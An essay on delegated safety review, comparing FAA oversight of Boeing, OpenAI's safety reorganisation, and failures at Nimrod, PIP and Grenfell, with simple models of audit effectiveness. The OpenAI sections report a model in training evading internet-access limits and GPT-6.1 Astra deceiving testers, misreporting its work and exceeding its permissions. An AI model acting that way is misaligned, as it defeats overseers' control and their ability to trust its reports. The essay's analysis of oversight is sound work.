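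The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* found that Boeing had reorganised the management of its delegates, which left managers fewer opportunities to interfere or retaliate. But retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the ranking that determines whom the company sends on unpaid leave first. Employees, including delegates, doubted that they could report a safety concern openly without suffering for it. The panel did not measure how often retaliation occurred, but a delegate who expects retaliation may stay silent even if it never happens.

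The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing. The FAA agreed with all of them in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

The FAA had also stopped Boeing's delegates from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. According to View from the Wing, FAA officials tried to return this authority in August 2023, but the inspector general found that they had no objective criteria for doing so and had based their case for the 787 on three inspections. After a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA held off on returning it.

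The FAA ran a better test before its next attempt to let Boeing certify its own aircraft. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft on alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). The agency compared the results over eight months and found that aircraft quality was similar whichever of them issued the certificates. On 20 July 2026, it let Boeing resume issuing all the certificates for both models (FAA, 2026). FAA inspectors can now spend more time on earlier stages of production, which is attractive for an agency that has struggled to complete its inspections at United Airlines.

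Eight months of alternating weeks is much stronger evidence than three inspections, because Boeing and the FAA were judging aircraft from the same factories over the same period. But they did not check the same aircraft, and Boeing's delegates knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors. The FAA could learn more from back-checks, re-inspecting a few randomly chosen aircraft just after Boeing certified them. It could also continue these after the trial, when delegates might be less careful.

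Inspections for airworthiness certificates would not have stopped the MAX crashes, because inspectors check aircraft against the approved design, and the FAA had approved the software on both aircraft. The July decision does not let Boeing approve the design of a new model by itself. But Boeing employees still approve many smaller design decisions, because the FAA renewed the company's wider delegated authority for three years in May 2025.

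### In-house reviewers at OpenAI

A safety reviewer at an AI developer is in much the same position as a Boeing employee to whom the FAA delegates certification work, except that no regulator approves the reviewer's appointment or routinely audits a sample of their work. The company chooses its reviewers, decides what they examine, and can reassign or dismiss them.

Reviewers employed by the company they review have some legal protection. California's S.B. 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees responsible for critical safety risks who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. This protection is narrower than the rule in aviation. It covers a reviewer who warns the authorities, but not one whose manager ignores a request for another month of testing or gives them a small raise because they keep asking for delays.

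In July 2026, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told employees that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new job was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that this was the company's second such reorganisation of its safety staff in less than two years.

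Chen argued in the memo that safety work should be integrated with the development of new models and have "an earlier and more direct role" in launch decisions. This is a good reason to keep reviewers close to researchers. A reviewer who joins a project early can ask for a different training method, but by a week before launch there is little to do except object.

Critics say a safety team inside a research organisation has less power to delay a product. A serious disagreement between separate heads of safety and research will probably reach the chief executive, whereas an executive who runs both teams can settle it privately, and may also be responsible for delivering the new model on time. The effect depends a lot on who holds that job, which is a weakness because the next person may have different priorities.

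A second change is still in dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW, and said the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

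The two accounts differ less than they seem to. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI can truthfully say that the work continues under one executive, whether or not the Preparedness team still exists in practice.

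Splitting up the work could improve it, because specialists would sit beside the engineers who can fix a problem. A central team can also end up producing reports that nobody acts on. But if the work is split, nobody might be responsible for risks that cross subjects. For example, a model might be only moderately good at biology and at hacking, but able to combine the two by breaking into a laboratory's computers. Jain could assign someone to look for such combinations, so it could still be possible to catch them under the new structure.

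### The resignation of David Robinson

In early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". In three and a half years at the company, he had helped draft its policy on severe risks and overseen the reports for 12 frontier model launches. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* quotes his complaint that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care.

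Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, finding out what goes wrong and then strengthening the safeguards. This works tolerably well for faults that the company can correct afterwards. But Robinson argued that it practically guarantees occasional failures, and that a more capable model might cause irreversible harm.

Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר* reports that the essay gave two examples. One was the attack on Hugging Face. The other came after OpenAI had improved its security in response, when a model in training got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system should have shut the model down automatically, but it only alerted staff. Robinson wanted AI companies to copy the layers of backup that protect nuclear plants and aircraft, so that one such failure would not matter.

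Robinson also considered staying to push for change but, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, thought this was next to impossible because everything moved so fast. This differs from what the Boeing delegates described. Even when no manager threatens a reviewer, the reviewer's concerns about one launch can go unaddressed if the next launch always comes before anyone has time to deal with them.

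OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. According to Mint, OpenAI was also expanding its real-time monitoring and its work with outside evaluators.

Robinson's account deserves weight because few people had seen so many launches from the inside. But it is one person's judgement of a culture, and someone who has just resigned in protest is likely to emphasise the worst. Other safety staff have stayed, and some may think they can achieve more there, but current employees are not free to speak to outsiders as frankly as Robinson did. No regulator had a routine way to check whether OpenAI was justified in firing the three safety researchers involved in METR's work.

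### The launch that OpenAI cancelled

The best evidence for OpenAI's reply came a few days before Robinson resigned. On 28 September, the company said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what it had permission to do.

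Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". A model that constantly stops to ask permission is of little use, and Astra had improved on this. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* reports that it was less "lazy" than its predecessor and better at finishing demanding work without help. But it sometimes started tasks without asking and tried to use outside tools and services when that might have been unsafe.

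The decision meant giving up a model more capable than the one OpenAI was already selling. OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products. This was its second sign of restraint in two months. In early August, it had slowed work on another model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached what it called a critical threshold. Both decisions came after the July merger, so they are some evidence against the fear that a safety team inside research cannot delay anything.

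There are reasons not to read too much into the cancellation. OpenAI was under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, so another incident would have been unusually damaging. The faults also made the model a worse product, because customers do not want an assistant that misreports its own work. Safety staff would find it harder to stop a model that customers loved but that might help a few people build a weapon.

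The loss was also smaller than it first appears. OpenAI plans to train the cancelled model further and base later GPT-6 models on it, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). This is a sensible use of an expensive model, as long as the later versions do not inherit its faults.

The main difficulty is that outsiders usually learn about an objection only if management accepts it. They can tell from one cancelled launch that internal review can stop a model, but not how often reviewers at OpenAI asked for a delay and did not get one.

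### When an insider is worth more than an outsider

In the search model, τ is the average number of hours a reviewer needs to find a defect, and it is small for an insider who knows the system well. Suppose τ is 10 hours for a company's own reviewer and 40 for an outsider. If each spends 20 hours reviewing the system, the insider has an 86% chance of finding the defect and the outsider has a 39% chance.

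Finding it is only useful if someone with the power to act hears about it. Let r be the chance that the insider's finding gets that far instead of stopping with a manager. To keep the example simple, the outsider always reports. The insider is then the better choice if

0.86 × r > 0.39

or in other words, if r is more than about 46%. An insider can therefore lose slightly more than half of all findings to pressure and still be worth more than an independent reviewer who knows the system much less well. This is a strong argument for delegation, and it explains why a regulator that replaced every delegate with its own staff could make aircraft less safe.

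But r is unlikely to be the same for every defect. A manager has no reason to hide a fault that takes an afternoon to fix. If r is 90% for such faults but only 20% for one that would cancel a launch, the insider has a 78% chance of getting the minor fault fixed and a 17% chance of bringing the serious one to someone who can act on it. The outsider's chance is still 39% for both. A company could then have an excellent record of fixing what its reviewers find while its most serious problems stay hidden.

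Using both reviewers is better than using either alone. If r is 50% and they search independently, the chance that at least one finds and reports the defect is 66%, compared with 43% for the insider alone. The outsider could also save a lot of time by asking the insider where to look. Embedded outside assessors can do this only if employees feel free to talk to them.

A company can also raise r directly. The panel at Boeing found that moving delegates into a better-protected unit helped, but that they were still exposed to retaliation through their salaries and their ranking for unpaid leave. An AI developer could give a board committee the final say over the pay and dismissal of senior safety reviewers, so that the people who want to launch a model cannot punish a reviewer for delaying it. The committee would have to understand the work well enough to tell a careful reviewer from an obstructive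 one.

Before a launch, reviewers could also record each serious objection, the name of the executive who accepted or overruled it, and the reason. If an outside assessor could read that record, the company could publish the number of objections it overruled alongside the number of launches it cancelled.

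## Reviews that check documents instead of systems

A record of overruled objections helps an outside assessor only if it is accurate and somebody reads it. The same is true of the test reports, risk registers and checklists that companies give reviewers. Much reviewing consists of reading such documents, and a reviewer can approve a product without examining the product itself.

### Why overloaded reviewers turn to paperwork

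Suppose a reviewer has 40 hours to check 20 new kettle designs, each with one serious defect. Reading the file on a design takes two hours. Testing a kettle takes 20 hours and finds the defect 90% of the time. The reviewer can read all 20 files or test two kettles.

Testing two kettles finds 1.8 defects on average. Reading the files finds more if over 9% of the defects have left some trace in them, and finds six if 30% have. Reading the files can therefore be the sensible choice for a reviewer who is short of time.

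No amount of extra reading would reveal the other 14 defects. They include faults that the manufacturer doesn't know about and any that it is hiding, which may well be worse than the faults it wrote down.

Paperwork also looks better to a manager. Twenty files read is 100% coverage, while two kettles tested is 10%.

Findings about documents are also easier to defend. A company can't dispute that a signature is missing, but it will probably contest a reviewer's opinion that its design is unsafe. The rules for certification auditors also push them toward findings about documents. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, reproduces the international rule that an auditor must record each failure against a specific requirement, with objective evidence. This protects companies from arbitrary findings,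 but an auditor who notices a danger that no requirement covers can warn the company and has no clear ground for failing it. About half the findings in the FAA audits of aircraft manufacturers were minor paperwork errors, perhaps partly for this reason.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who led the inquiry, said in a speech that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the fuselage that had no automatic fire suppression and that the crew could not reach.

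The Nimrod had a safety case that was supposed to deal with such dangers. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, carried out the first two phases of the work. A Ministry of Defence project team managed the aircraft and was BAE's customer. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to the inquiry's report, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

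BAE identified the aircraft's hazards and then assessed them. A hazard stayed "Open" until someone showed that it was under control, and "Unclassified" until someone rated its risk. The report's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, states that BAE left 40% of the hazards Open and 30% Unclassified. Hazard H73, a fire caused by the hot-air ducts, was in both groups.

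BAE handed over its work at meetings in 2004. The inquiry found that BAE gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not tell them how many hazards it had left unresolved.

QinetiQ could have discovered this by reading BAE's reports, but it supported the sign-off without having read any of them, according to Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009). QinetiQ had also sent a poorly briefed representative to a critical meeting and had never clarified what its role as independent adviser involved.

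The ministry's team had given the project to a fairly junior person with too little supervision. The team accepted BAE's work and then rated the outstanding hazards itself, classing H73 as "Tolerable". The inquiry considered the basis for these ratings plainly inadequate. By the end, three organisations had handled the safety case, and each could cite the others' involvement.

The fatal hazard was unresolved partly because BAE had planned the work badly, rushed it and cut corners. The people involved also assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so writing the safety case became "essentially a paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise", according to the inquiry, as quoted in Bruxelles2 (2009). That record was some evidence of safety, but it could not rule out a rare combination of a fuel leak and an exposed hot pipe.

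In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that this should have been a "wake-up call". The safety case was still unfinished, so the people writing it had several months to check their view of H73 against the rupture.

Staffing contributed to the failure. The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes severe financial pressure on the ministry, including a target of cutting the logistics organisation's output costs by 20% over about five years. But even a badly overstretched adviser could have found time to count the Open hazards in BAE's reports, which would have taken an hour at most.

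BAE accepted that it had not properly followed some of its own procedures. But it said the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The inquiry was much more confident about the cause. Whatever the cause, the ministry had accepted a safety case in which nobody had properly assessed a catastrophic fire hazard.

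The Nimrod's documents therefore did contain a warning, but the reviewers treated the existence of the documents as a sign that all was well. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter, easier to understand and "home-grown". A long list of unfinished work is harder to overlook in a short document. Lord Cullen had recommended safety cases after Piper Alpha so that operators would think through the dangers on their own platforms, but people who assume from the start that a system is safe have little reason to do that.

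### The breast implants with the wrong silicone

Careful reading would have been enough with the Nimrod, but the file for the breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was false. PIP told its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, that it used an approved medical silicone gel, but filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial one. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants.

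TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 to check its quality system. It announced every visit, so PIP had time to hide the industrial gel. The auditors never tested an implant or examined the company's business records. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland. She argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel.

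Suppose a factory sells 100,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of gel, so it needs 30,000 kilograms of gel a year. If the invoices show that it bought only 10,000 kilograms of the approved gel, the other two thirds came from somewhere else. The auditor is still checking documents, but the supplier wrote the invoices, and the auditor can ask the supplier for its copies. A manufacturer can forge its own production records much more easily than another company's accounts.

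The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case in February 2017. According to the court's press release, a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at business records. If it had evidence that a device might not comply, however, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. This gave notified bodies a reason not to look hard, because an auditor who never opens a manufacturer's invoices is unlikely to find evidence that triggers the duty.

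*Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (Palmer and Campbell, 2017) explains that the court confirmed that notified bodies exist to protect device users, but left national courts to decide whether victims could claim damages from them. The national courts disagreed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year, although in 2020 it accepted in another PIP case that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. In France, National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a commercial court in Toulon had already held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it. An appeal court overturned that decision, but in 2021 the Paris court of appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

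EU law has since become stricter. Under the 2017 regulation on medical devices, a notified body must visit the manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years, and must test samples or watch the manufacturer test them. Five years is a long gap, but a manufacturer using the wrong gel would have to keep it hidden the whole time because it wouldn't know when the visit was coming.

### What an AI management certificate covers

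The best-known certificate for AI is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. The certificate covers an organisation's AI management system, which ISO (2025) defines as the connected elements an organisation uses to set AI policies and objectives, and the processes for achieving them. It does not cover how any particular model behaves.

Suppose a company's policy requires staff to test each new model for racial bias. An auditor would check that the policy exists, that someone is responsible for the tests, and that a sample of models have test records. The auditor would probably interview the person responsible. The standard does not require the auditor to run a bias test.

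ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules for the organizations that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, and accreditation bodies can use it to assess those organizations. A company's first audit has two stages. In stage 1, auditors review the management system's design on paper and judge whether the company is ready for stage 2. Stage 1 typically takes only a day or two, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*. In stage 2, auditors check whether the management system works in practice and whether the company follows its own policies and procedures.

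A company could pass by faithfully following weak policies, but the rules require auditors to confirm that it has identified the controls its risks call for. An absurdly weak policy should fail that test, but a mediocre one is harder to reject because the auditors have to argue that the company misjudged its risks.

The rules that NABCB reproduces require each auditor to have at least four years' experience in information technology or data protection and one year with AI systems. The certification body may not advise the client on AI management, and the person who decides on the certificate cannot be one of the auditors.

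The rules on access are looser. The auditors must agree the dates with the client in advance, and the client normally provides a guide to accompany each auditor. Before the audit, the client can declare that some material, such as source code or raw data, is too sensitive for the auditors to see. If the certification body thinks it cannot do an adequate audit without that material, it must refuse to start. A certification body that wants the client's business therefore has a reason to decide that the audit will be adequate without it.

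Every certificate must state that it does not authorise the company to label its products as certified. NSAI, Ireland's national standards body, tells potential clients that certification signals to customers and regulators that their AI systems are "governed with care". That phrase fairly describes a good management system, but a customer could still easily take it to mean that someone has examined the AI.

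### How many days an audit lasts

ISO/IEC 42006 also sets how much time auditors have. The calculation starts from the number of people involved in the AI's life cycle and the company's role. A "producer" is responsible for designing, developing, testing and deploying AI products, according to Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*. The table gives some of the starting points from JSA's *JIS Q42006*, the Japanese version of the standard. A day means eight hours of one auditor's work.

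| People involved in the AI life cycle | Producer | Provider or user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 days | 3.5 days | 6.5 days |
| 86–125 | 12 days | 8 days | 16 days |
| 876–1,175 | 18.5 days | 12.5 days | 24.5 days |
| 4,351–5,450 | 25 days | 16.5 days | 33.5 days |
| 8,501–10,700 | 28 days | 18.5 days | 37.5 days |

The certification body then adds time for complications. One worked example in the standard is a producer with 125 people and a single AI system, which customers use in cars. The starting point is 12 days. The company operates under two sets of regulations, and the second adds one day. It also has two safety measures ("controls") beyond the standard's own list, at a tenth of a day each. The total is

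12 + 1 + 0.2 = 13.2 days

or about 106 hours. Auditors should normally spend at least 70% of that, about nine days, examining the company on site or remotely. The rest is for planning and writing the report. In each of the next two years, a follow-up audit takes about a third of the original time, or 4.4 days here. These follow-ups consist of reading documents and meeting staff, often with only a sample of the controls, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*.

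Certification bodies can instead use the standard's second method, which adjusts the starting number of days by a percentage based on scores for the company's business and its AI systems. For a similar producer with 125 people, this adds 10% to 50%, for a total of 13.2 to 18 days. Two honest certification bodies could therefore quote the same client quite different amounts of work.

Audit time grows much more slowly than headcount. A producer with 125 people gets 46 minutes of audit per person, and one with 5,000 people gets 2.4 minutes. This is partly reasonable, because a single policy can cover thousands of employees. But a larger company usually has more AI systems, and the auditors may have to examine a smaller share of them. The standard's guidance suggests adding one to two days for each system beyond the fifth, and half a day to two days for a high-risk or sensitive one.

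The calculation does not directly account for what a model can do. A company with 125 people working on a chess program and one with 125 people working on a model that finds security flaws both start at 12 days. The second might get another day or two if the certification body considers the system high-risk. That may be enough time to check who is responsible for the model, but CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, where the danger came from a combination of flaws, suggests that it would not be enough to find out whether the model is safe.

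### Who examines the system under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, the maker of a hiring tool follows a procedure called internal control, set out in Annex VI. The company verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its own technical documentation, and checks that the way it designed and monitors the tool matches that documentation. The Act separately requires the company to test the tool during development, so the documentation should contain real test results. But no outsider has to repeat the tests or even read the documentation before the tool goes on sale.

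The Annex VII procedure gives more power to an outsider, the notified body. The notified body reads the technical documentation and can get full access to the data that the company used to train and test the system. It can ask for further evidence or tests. If it is not satisfied with the company's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself.

A notified body can get access to the trained model only after it has exhausted all other reasonable ways of verifying that the system complies, and it has to explain why it needs the model. This protects trade secrets, but it also means that the body can approve a system without anyone outside the company having run it, as long as the file has no obvious problems.

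| Assessment | Who reads the documentation | Who tests the system |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool, internal control | The company's staff. National authorities may ask for it later. | The company |
| Biometric system, notified-body procedure | The notified body | The company, and the notified body if the company's tests are inadequate |
| AI in a medical device, from August 2028 | The notified body, under device law and the AI Act together | The company, and the notified body if the company's tests are inadequate |
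| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The certification body | The company, under its own procedures |

Notified bodies may turn out to use their testing powers often, although a heavy caseload would discourage it.

### The dispute over Delve

Software can now collect evidence and draft compliance reports much faster than staff could. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, an American start-up that sells such software, of helping clients obtain certificates they had not earned. The disputed certificates cover data security and privacy, but companies could use the same kind of software for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard.

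Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports a whistleblower's allegations that Delve produced identical audit reports for different clients, fabricated evidence of security controls, and sent certification work to unaccredited firms overseas. It also reports that Delve disputes the allegations and attributes the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the allegations "falsified", according to Infinity Compliance.

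Similar wording in audit reports is weak evidence of fraud, because auditors reuse text and two honest reports on different companies might describe the same test identically. Matching exceptions or numbers of employees sampled would be much more suspicious. To settle the matter, an investigator would have to go to the clients and check whether the controls in the reports existed.

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that if the certificates are flawed, the legal risk may fall on the companies that relied on them. A client that bought the software in good faith might not know that its report was wrong. Automation is useful for gathering evidence, such as by reading security settings directly from a company's computers. It becomes dangerous if the same system writes both the evidence and the conclusion, and the human auditor only signs.

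### Checks that would expose a false file

Documents are the best evidence for some questions. Only a record can show who was responsible for a decision two years ago, or whether a company chose its pass mark before it saw the test results. A test plan can also reveal that nobody intended to test for a particular danger. After an accident, investigators need records to work out what people knew. Haddon-Cave could trace H73 through three organisations because they had written so much down.

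A company's file is weak evidence that its product is safe when the company may be dishonest or mistaken. Suppose 5% of companies have a false file. An honest company passes a document review 90% of the time, and a dishonest one passes 85% of the time because it wrote the file to pass. If a company passes, the chance that its file is false drops only from 5% to 4.7%. Now suppose a surprise test of the product itself passes 95% of honest companies and 10% of dishonest ones. If a company passes this test, the chance that its file is false drops to about 0.6%.

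A reviewer who cannot test everything can trace a random sample of claims back to their source. If a tenth of the entries in a file are false, checking 29 at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one false entry. Each check has to go beyond the file, for instance to the computer that ran a test or the supplier that sold a material, because a careful forger can make the pages of a file agree with each other.

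The simplest direct check of an AI system is to rerun some of the company's reported tests. The reviewer should run them on the version that customers use, since the company may have changed the model after testing it. A digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's files, can show whether two copies are identical. For a hiring tool, the reviewer could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the rankings.

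Reviewers can test procedures in a similar way. If a company claims to investigate every complaint within a week, the reviewer could submit a realistic complaint through the public website and see whether the company does so. The reviewer could also take an incident from the news and ask for the company's records of it. Under ISO/IEC 42006, audit teams are already expected to be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the part of the management system that failed, so these tests would not require new skills.

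Most of these checks take hours or days, so an auditor with 13 days could do a few by spending less time reading documents. They work best for catching false claims. To find a fault the company has never noticed, the auditor has to design a new test, which takes far longer than rerunning an old one.

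## Audits of other auditors

An accreditation body mostly examines a certification body's procedures and a sample of its files. If the certification body has only read the manufacturer's documents, two organisations will have vouched for a product that neither has tested.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, used the phrase "control of control" for arrangements in which one body checks how another does its checking. In a kettle factory, for example, staff test the kettles, an auditor checks that the factory has a testing procedure and follows it, and an accreditation body checks the auditor's own procedure in the same way. Power thought such arrangements had spread because inspecting a large organisation directly is expensive and needs expertise that a general auditor lacks. He also argued that organisations respond by producing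 whatever an auditor can check, which may improve their records more than their work. The book is mainly theory and does not measure how often this happens.

### How much each extra layer can find

Let s be the share of serious defects that leave a trace in the file, such as a failed test or a missing result. There are n layers of auditors. Each layer reads the same file and independently finds half of the traceable defects, so the share of these that every layer misses is 0.5^n. The share of all defects that at least one layer finds is therefore

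s(1 − 0.5^n)

If 40% of defects appear in the file, one layer of auditing finds 20% of all defects and three layers find 35%. No number of layers can find more than 40%, because the other defects are only in the product.

Real layers are likely to do worse, because a higher auditor usually reads the lower auditor's report rather than the whole file. The last column of the table assumes that each report preserves only half of the traces its author overlooked.

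| Layers | Defects found if every layer reads the whole file | Defects found if each layer reads only the report below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 25% |
| 3 | 35% | 26% |
| Upper limit | 40% | 27% |

The formula leaves out one benefit of extra layers. Auditors who expect someone to check their work have a reason to do it properly, so the first layer may find more than half of the traceable defects.

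Testing a few approved products can show how many defects auditors miss when they read the files. Suppose 100 of 1,000 kettle designs have a serious defect, and three layers of auditors who all read the whole file find 35 of them. Someone then tests 50 of the 965 approved designs, chosen at random, with a test that always detects the defect. On average, this finds three or four of the remaining 65 defective designs. There is a 97% chance of finding at least one, and the number found gives a rough estimate of how many are left.

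### The certificates for Grenfell's cladding

The council's overworked surveyor and the unreliable certificates for the cladding were both weak points at Grenfell Tower. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) traces the certificates back to the manufacturers' fire tests.

Arconic made the panels used at Grenfell. Builders could rivet them flat to a frame or, as at Grenfell, have them folded into trays called cassettes and hang them on rails. In December 2004 a French laboratory tested both versions. The riveted panels appeared to earn a European rating of B, although an Arconic employee later wrote of "arranging" the system to pass. The laboratory stopped the cassette test after 850 seconds because the panels were giving off too much heat.

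The British Board of Agrément (BBA), a certification body, issued a certificate for the panels in January 2008. Arconic's contract required it to disclose its test data, but it sent the BBA only the result for riveted panels. The inquiry concluded that Arconic had deliberately and dishonestly concealed the test of the cassette version. The BBA's file did not contain that test, but the BBA could have noticed that it had no result for cassettes. The laboratory's report limited the B rating to riveted panels, yet the BBA's certificate covered both versions without distinction.

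The certificate also said that the panels "may be regarded as having a Class 0 surface", although the BBA had the relevant British test results only for a fire-retardant version. An Arconic employee reviewed the draft at least three times, and the BBA accepted all the wording he proposed. Arconic argued that designers were responsible for checking that the panels suited their building. The inquiry partly accepted this, but said that designers used the certificate to make that check and that Arconic had withheld information they needed.

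The tower's insulation had a certificate from Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents council building control departments. The insulation's manufacturer, Celotex, had failed a large-scale fire test in February 2014. It passed another in May with the help of noncombustible magnesium oxide boards, which the test report omitted. In August, LABC issued a certificate that implied the insulation was suitable for tall buildings in general. LABC took the wording, including a typing error, from a Celotex email. Four peer reviewers had voted for the certificate without seeing the laboratory's classification report.

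LABC's marketing described such a certificate as a "fast track" because council departments would not have to repeat the assessment. Extra layers help in the formula because the reviewers at each layer check again, but LABC was offering manufacturers an approval that gave the next reviewer a reason not to.

The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) oversaw the BBA and BRE, the laboratory that ran the large-scale fire tests. Its policy was to assess each category of BBA certificate at least once every four years, but it assessed wall and cladding certificates only once between 2008 and 2016. It was also supposed to watch a large-scale fire test every four years, but it has no record of watching one from 2008 to 2011 and watched only one from 2012 to 2016.

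More frequent visits of the same kind might not have helped much. UKAS tended to look at the BBA's general paperwork rather than at whether its technical judgements were sound. The BBA's contract with Arconic summarised the fire assessment in phrases such as "behaviour under fire" and did not describe the steps, so a UKAS assessor who compared the BBA's work with the contract could not tell whether the BBA had skipped any.

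UKAS had a second chance to find the defect after the fire. Its assessors visited the BBA in July and August 2017 to examine the certificate for these panels. In July they required only two corrections, one to the certificate's statements about tall buildings and one to the company's name. They reported that appropriate test data supported the certificate, and did not notice that the data covered only riveted panels. The lead assessor had worked for the BBA until 2012. The assessors missed the defect despite having the right file and strong reason to read it carefully, so the formula's assumption that each layer finds half of the traceable defects may be too optimistic.

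UKAS also got most of its income from fees paid by the organisations it assessed. Its strongest sanction was to withdraw accreditation, which was voluntary. In 2021 one of its assessors wrote a critical report on BRE. BRE objected, and UKAS replaced the report with a milder version without consulting the assessor, then withdrew that one as well. He made many adverse findings at BRE's next assessment that summer, but the inquiry thought the longer history of failures had been overlooked.

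UKAS told the inquiry that its systems had needed improvement. In its statement on the final report, UKAS said it had changed its assessment processes to reflect the lessons of the fire.

The inquiry recommended that manufacturers give a new construction regulator the full testing history of each product, and that certificates include all the supporting test results. A failed test would then be in the file unless the manufacturer hid it, so the regulator would also need to ask the laboratories which tests they had run.

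### Inferences from inferences

The National House Building Council (NHBC), the largest private building control body in England and Wales, approved materials similar to those on Grenfell Tower for many other tall buildings, though it did not work on Grenfell itself. Builders could satisfy the official guidance by using insulation that hardly burns, or by passing a fire test on a large mock-up of the whole wall. In 2014 an industry group published guidance, drafted at NHBC, that recommended a third option called a desktop study. In such a study, a specialist would use earlier test results to predict how an untested wall would behave in a fire.

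Such a prediction can be reasonable if the specialist is competent and the earlier tests used similar walls. A revision in 2015 let any suitably qualified fire specialist write the studies, and the quality of the studies began to fall. NHBC had only one qualified fire engineer, John Lewis, to examine them until a second joined in 2016.

Builders kept sending NHBC much the same study with small changes. In July 2016, NHBC told them it no longer needed one for three common types of wall. One type could combine aluminium composite panels with the insulation used at Grenfell, as long as the panels had the right fire ratings. Diane Marshall, NHBC's head of technical services, told the inquiry that NHBC made the change partly because the studies were poor and reviewing so many similar ones was a burden. The burden was real, but if the studies were poor, NHBC should not have based a general rule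 on them.

Marshall and a colleague accepted that the new guidance was inferred from assessments that were themselves inferred from test data. NHBC published it without input from the fire laboratories, and no wall with such panels had passed a large-scale test. Each inference adds a chance of error. If a specialist's prediction is right 80% of the time, and a general rule based on such predictions preserves the right answer 80% of the time, both steps are right only 64% of the time. A bad rule also affects every building that uses it, not just the one building that a study covers.

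NHBC presented the guidance on 7 July 2016, the day the council signed off the Grenfell refurbishment, so it had no effect on the tower's design. NHBC withdrew the guidance two weeks after the fire. Lewis, who had drafted it, told the inquiry that NHBC should never have produced it.

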